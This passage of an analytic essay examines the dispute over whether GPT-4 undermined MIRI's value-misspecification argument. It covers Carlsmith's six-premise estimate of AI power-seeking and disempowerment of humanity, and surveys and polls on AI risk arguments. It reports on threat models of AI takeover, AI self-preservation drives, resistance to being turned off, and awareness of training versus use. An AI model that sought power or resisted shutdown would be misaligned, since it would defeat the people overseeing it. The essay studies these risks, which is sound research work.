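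The cauldron example was just as ambiguous. Barnett took Soares to mean that a real AI might badly misread a simple instruction. Bensinger, who had worked on MIRI's write-ups of the example, said it was a theoretical toy problem showing that nobody could write a simple formal description of an agent that fills a cauldron and then stops. MIRI had chosen a children's cartoon partly to make clear it wasn't discussing real robots, though Bensinger came to think another example would have caused less confusion.

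Barnett's best evidence may be a page on Arbital, a site that explained alignment ideas, which he assumed Yudkowsky had written. The page describes a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns its true value to humans. According to the page, having such a function would probably solve "the whole problem" of value identification, but as of 2017 no formal proposal for something similar had survived criticism. This suggests that MIRI saw value identification as important and unsolved. But the function would have to capture human values "in all its glory", while GPT-4 offers an ordinary person's judgement of a situation described in words. Barnett noticed this difference and replied that surviving advanced AI shouldn't require anything so perfect.

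Yudkowsky wished that someone had archived his old conversations so he could prove what he had expected. He wrote that because nobody had predicted GPT-4, he had not phrased his explanations to prevent people from misreading them after it arrived. In May 2024 he added a note to the 2007 essay, insisting that it was only about the complexity of what has to go into an AI. One reader who later reviewed *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* found this hard to believe and argued that someone who first read the old essays in 2024 would know their contents better than someone who remembered them from 2008. That is probably true of the essays' wording, but less clearly true of what Yudkowsky meant.

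A year after the post, Barnett still held his view but regretted his careless language. He restated the view as a claim about a wider group, writing that around 2015 many people on LessWrong expected programmers to give a general AI a specific goal, which it would then follow rigidly to disastrous extremes. He thought this fear was misguided when applied to language models, because they usually do what their users intend. This version is clearer, but nobody surveyed LessWrong users about that expectation in 2015.

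One reviewer, who said they had changed their mind, recalled that in 2007 "we" thought nobody could safely extract even approximate human values into a convenient form, and said that by 2023 a language model had done it. Another reviewer called the post extremely important but thought the discussion had "essentially failed to make progress".

### Records from before 2023

In 2015, it would have been useful to ask people how likely it was that an AI would judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary adult years before superintelligence, and how much they would lower their estimate of the danger if that happened. No survey, bet or forecasting question from before 2023 seems to have covered this. AI Impacts asked about Russell's argument as a whole. In his 2021 survey, Bensinger asked about AI doing things its makers didn't intend, which could result from failure at either task. The 2020 survey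 of scenarios also did not separate the two tasks.

A few less formal records come closer. In 2010 a LessWrong commenter wrote that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English, and Yudkowsky praised the line. Barnett cited this as some evidence that Yudkowsky had expected AI to grasp human concepts only shortly before superintelligence, or even later. Bensinger objected, correctly, that a belief about when AI would master language isn't a belief that language was a major part of the alignment problem. Still, someone who expects AI to master language at around the same time as it reaches superintelligence has little reason to plan on using that mastery to make superintelligence safe, because there would be hardly any time to do it.

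Soares recalled a more relevant prediction from late 2021 or early 2022, when staff at OpenAI, or possibly Anthropic, suggested testing whether language models had trouble with ethical questions. He remembered telling them that such questions would be no harder for a model than any others. If he remembered correctly, GPT-4's moral answers were what he expected. But he introduced the story with "if memory serves" and included no written record of the conversation.

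According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Vael Gates interviewed about 100 AI researchers in March 2022, presenting standard arguments about AI risk and asking for their reactions. The interviews recorded the researchers' reasons but not probabilities. They are valuable because they predate ChatGPT, but they covered AI researchers in general, not the people at MIRI whose beliefs were in dispute.

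Bensinger explains MIRI's lack of forecasts by comparing predicting superintelligence to predicting space travel. People could have known from physics that humans would one day send a probe to the Moon long before anyone could say when, or what rockets would be able to do in five years. This is a fair reason not to give dates, but it leaves outsiders with very little to check before the predicted outcome, as Barnett and his colleagues at Mechanize later complained.

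The dispute produced one new prediction. Barnett asked Soares to name something that people could do but language models still couldn't by, say, 2028. Soares imagined training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect the model to come up with an indirect answer, such as that they should do what people would want after long and careful reflection. This prediction has a date and could turn out false, but Soares called it only tangentially relevant, and checking it would require training a capable model on old text alone.

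### What a single number loses

Asking everyone in 2015 and again in 2023 for their estimate of the total risk would not have settled the dispute. An argument for the risk might have two premises. Premise A is that people will build AI powerful enough to take over, and premise B is that such an AI, if built, will have bad goals. Three people might each give the argument a 9% chance of being right, and then new evidence might convince all three that premise B has only a 10% chance.

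| | Premise A | Premise B before | Total before | Premise B after | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 90% | 10% | 9% | 10% | 9% |
| Second person | 10% | 90% | 9% | 10% | 1% |
| Third person | 30% | 30% | 9% | 10% | 3% |

The first person is right to stay at 9%, because they never thought bad goals were likely. The three original totals did not show this, so an observer might have accused that person of ignoring the evidence.

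The group's opinion is also unclear. The average of the three original totals is 9%, but the average for each premise is about 43%, and multiplying those two averages gives about 19%. The gap of about 10 percentage points is the covariance between the premises, which is negative because the people who find one premise likely tend to find the other unlikely. After the evidence, everyone agrees about premise B, so both methods give about 4%.

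Philosophers know a yes-or-no version of this problem as the discursive dilemma. Suppose one member of a committee accepts premises A and B, a second accepts only A and a third accepts only B. A majority accepts each premise, so a committee that votes on the premises will endorse the conclusion, but one that votes directly on the conclusion will reject it by two to one. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgements if it allows every rational combination of individual views, counts members equally and decides every proposition in the same way.

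When a survey reports that the AI safety community gives a median risk of 30%, its organisers have in effect let people vote on the conclusion. Combining the same people's answers premise by premise might have produced a quite different number, and neither number would be the group's true belief.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith made the best-known attempt to put a number on each step. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he broke one argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability that all six premises are true.

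| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands what power would let it do, and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Building it so that it never seeks power in unintended ways is much harder than building an attractive version that does | 40% | 21% |
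| Some of these systems seek power and cause great harm, such as over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

A reader who disagrees with Carlsmith's total can find which premise causes the disagreement. His greatest doubts are about how hard it is to build safe systems and whether people would regain control after things went wrong.

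Reviewers of the report assigned probabilities to the same premises, and their overall estimates ranged from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Soares. Soares, who was at MIRI, had therefore given numbers for parts of the argument before GPT-4. But the third premise covers both of the tasks that Barnett later separated. An AI might seek power because nobody could specify what people value, or because nobody could make it pursue what they had specified, and we can't tell from Soares's answer which of these he expected.

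Carlsmith also mentioned Adamczewski and others who thought the case for AI risk had changed, and he saw some of this change himself. But he said that for him and several people he knew, the basic idea had stayed the same. Advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and if they had bad objectives, they might have reason to disempower people. He put less weight than some earlier writers on a sudden jump in ability, and tried not to rely on the idea of an AI maximising a fixed function. He published his version of the argument in April 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT, so it can't have been an attempt to save the case for AI risk in response to chatbots.

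In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his total had risen above 10%. His original estimate was one of the most informative records in the field, but the note doesn't give new figures for the premises, so readers couldn't tell what he had changed his mind about. Raising either the third or the fifth premise from 40% to 78% would have been enough to reach 10%. Expecting powerful AI sooner would not have been enough by itself, since even certainty about the first premise brings the total only to 7.9%.

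He warned people to hold all these numbers "very lightly". He thought the premises weren't precise enough for a prediction market, and that making them more precise could exclude scenarios that matter. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) illustrates the difficulty. It restates Carlsmith's premises as claims to compare with evidence, and notes that they differ slightly from his. One of its claims is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. The nearest part of Carlsmith's argument is about an AI's understanding of what gaining power would do, so experiments might confirm one without confirming the other.

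Working backwards from a person's total probability of doom doesn't recover their premises either. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) divides the risk into four probabilities and chooses values that match the totals of well-known people, which range from 0% for the computer scientist Yann LeCun to almost 100% for Yudkowsky. It rightly calls these values "rough numerical guesses", since many other sets of four would match each total equally well.

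### Do long arguments make the risk look too small?

Multiplying many probabilities can make almost anything look unlikely. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, and Carlsmith discusses the problem in his report.

One cause is estimating the later premises without imagining that the earlier ones have turned out true. Suppose someone thinks alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that each of six premises has a 90% chance of being true if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Taken alone, each premise has a 50% chance, and multiplying the six together gives 1.6%. But if the first premise turns out true, alignment is probably hard, so the later premises are each much more than 50% likely. The correct probability that all six are true is half of 0.9⁶, or about 27%.

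Caution about extreme numbers also lowers the final estimate. Someone who is 99% sure of each of six steps, but writes 90% to sound modest, reports a combined probability of 53% when their actual beliefs imply 94%. A chain of premises also leaves out any route to the conclusion that bypasses one of them. Carlsmith acknowledged this when he called his argument only one version of the worry.

These mistakes are avoidable. Carlsmith tells readers to assume, for each premise, that the earlier ones hold, and he added an appendix that restates the argument in fewer steps and as a case for a good outcome. If the versions give very different totals, at least one needs correcting. Estimates can also be too high, because a detailed story often makes an event seem more likely than it is. Someone who refuses to break up the argument still relies on its premises, but nobody can inspect the numbers they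 would have given them.

The bias also matters less for tracking changes of mind than for judging the size of the risk. If a person always understates the probability of the third premise by about the same amount, a rise from 40% to 60% still shows that they changed their mind.

### Polls about the arguments

Two later projects asked about reasons without asking for a probability at each step. In August 2024 AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* set out each argument with counterarguments and invited readers to rate the arguments in polls. In the first argument, people build AI systems that pursue goals but fail to make those goals compatible with human welfare. The systems become competent enough to achieve those goals, and so control the future. The counterarguments include that AI might not tend to have goals that are bad for humans, and that the same reasoning seems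 to apply to corporations.

The Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists people who had discussed this first argument favourably: Nick Bostrom in 2014, Paul Christiano in 2021, Ajeya Cotra in 2023 and Yudkowsky in 2024. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how suddenly AI will become powerful and how likely it is to kill everyone, but both accept roughly the same four steps, so a poll on the whole argument would put them on the same side. Such a poll also would not show where Barnett and MIRI disagree, because people could fail to give AI suitable goals by failing at either of Barnett's two tasks.

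On LessWrong, readers of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* discussed what the poll should ask. One suggested asking for the total probability of catastrophe a person would give after seeing one argument, rather than how many times more likely the argument made catastrophe seem, because the arguments' effects aren't independent. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* similarly notes that some of the arguments reach the same disaster by the same path and differ only in the concepts they use. If two such arguments each support a 10% risk, the total is still 10%, not 19%. Another reader was worried about AI but thought none of the ten arguments explained why very well.

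Katja Grace and Nathan Young also tried the arguments on the American public, curious whether the ones they found weakest would fail to convince other people too. Grace (2024), in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, calls the results very confusing and reports that they ended up running four versions of the survey. It is evidently harder to measure which argument persuades people than to ask how worried they are.

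Severin Field comes closer to asking about premises in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field based the statements on common objections in 42 of the Gates interviews.

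| Statement | Agreed | Mean: safety researchers | Mean: academics | Mean: industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
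| Drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers and academics nearly agreed that advanced AI will want to preserve itself, but they were much further apart on whether people could turn it off. A total risk estimate could not have revealed this difference. Someone trying to persuade the academics would do better to talk about whether AI can be turned off than about what it will want. But the safety group probably had only seven members, since its averages are all multiples of one-seventh, and most of them came through the fellowship that supported the survey.

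Field found that people who thought AIs would be tools without goals also tended to think that the risks were overstated and that an off switch would work. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view and contrasts it with the "uncontrollable agent" view. But answers didn't always fit these two views. Since 42% thought AGI too distant to worry about and 77% wanted researchers to be concerned about catastrophe, at least 19% must have agreed with both statements, unless many people skipped one of them. Those who agreed with both may have had other catastrophes in mind.

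Field suggests that unfamiliarity with AI safety research explains much of the scepticism, but *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* offers only modest support for this. Sixty-three percent of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as self-preservation. But the correlation between knowing the term and disagreeing that risks are overstated was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Field also had respondents rate the statements again after reading a short, randomly assigned passage. Most barely changed their answers, whichever passage they read. This gives no sign that missing information was the main obstacle, although a few minutes' reading is a weak test.

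More than a year after Barnett's post, the survey that came closest to the dispute's central premise still did not cover it. None of the nine statements was about whether an AI that can say what people value will act on those values.

### Refinement or rescue

Probabilities for each premise would have helped people assess the charge that MIRI changed its argument to protect its conclusion. For example, someone in 2015 might have given an 80% chance of failing to specify human values and, if they were specified, a 50% chance of failing to make an AI pursue them. Success requires both steps, so its chance was 20% × 50% = 10%, and the risk was 90%. If this person lowered the first chance of failure to 20% after seeing GPT-4 in 2023 and changed nothing else, the risk would fall to 60%.

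If they still answer 90%, they must have raised the chance of failing at the second task from 50% to 87.5%. If they have an independent reason for the increase, such as experiments in which trained models pursued goals their makers had not intended, the change is a refinement. If their only reason is that it keeps the total at 90%, it is an ad hoc rescue. Someone who had already written 20% and 87.5% in 2015 would also have a total of 90% in both years, but would have no change to explain. MIRI's defence amounts to saying that its researchers were always more like this second person, but nobody wrote down the numbers that could confirm it.

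Such numbers could make it easier to spot a suspicious change of belief than to clear anyone of suspicion, because they show that a belief changed but not whether the change was justified. Judging that requires the stated reasons. Comparing the numbers also requires everyone to read the premise the same way. In 2015 Barnett and Yudkowsky might both have given "value identification is hard" a 95% chance, one thinking of a list of what people care about and the other of a target that stays safe when a superintelligence pursues it. They would still have discovered the misunderstanding only in 2023, as they in fact did. A good question would have needed an example of success, such as an AI whose moral judgements most adults accept.

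Some researchers now revise a single part of their case in public. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* discusses the fear that training a model only to predict text might produce an agent with goals of its own. Its author lowered an earlier estimate of this danger from 5% to 10% down to between 1% and 5%, because models had remained predictors even as companies made them much larger. The author adds that most of the difficulty was always expected to lie elsewhere, as MIRI also told Barnett. But this author gives both estimates and the reason for the change, so a reader can check whether some other part of the estimate has since been raised to compensate.
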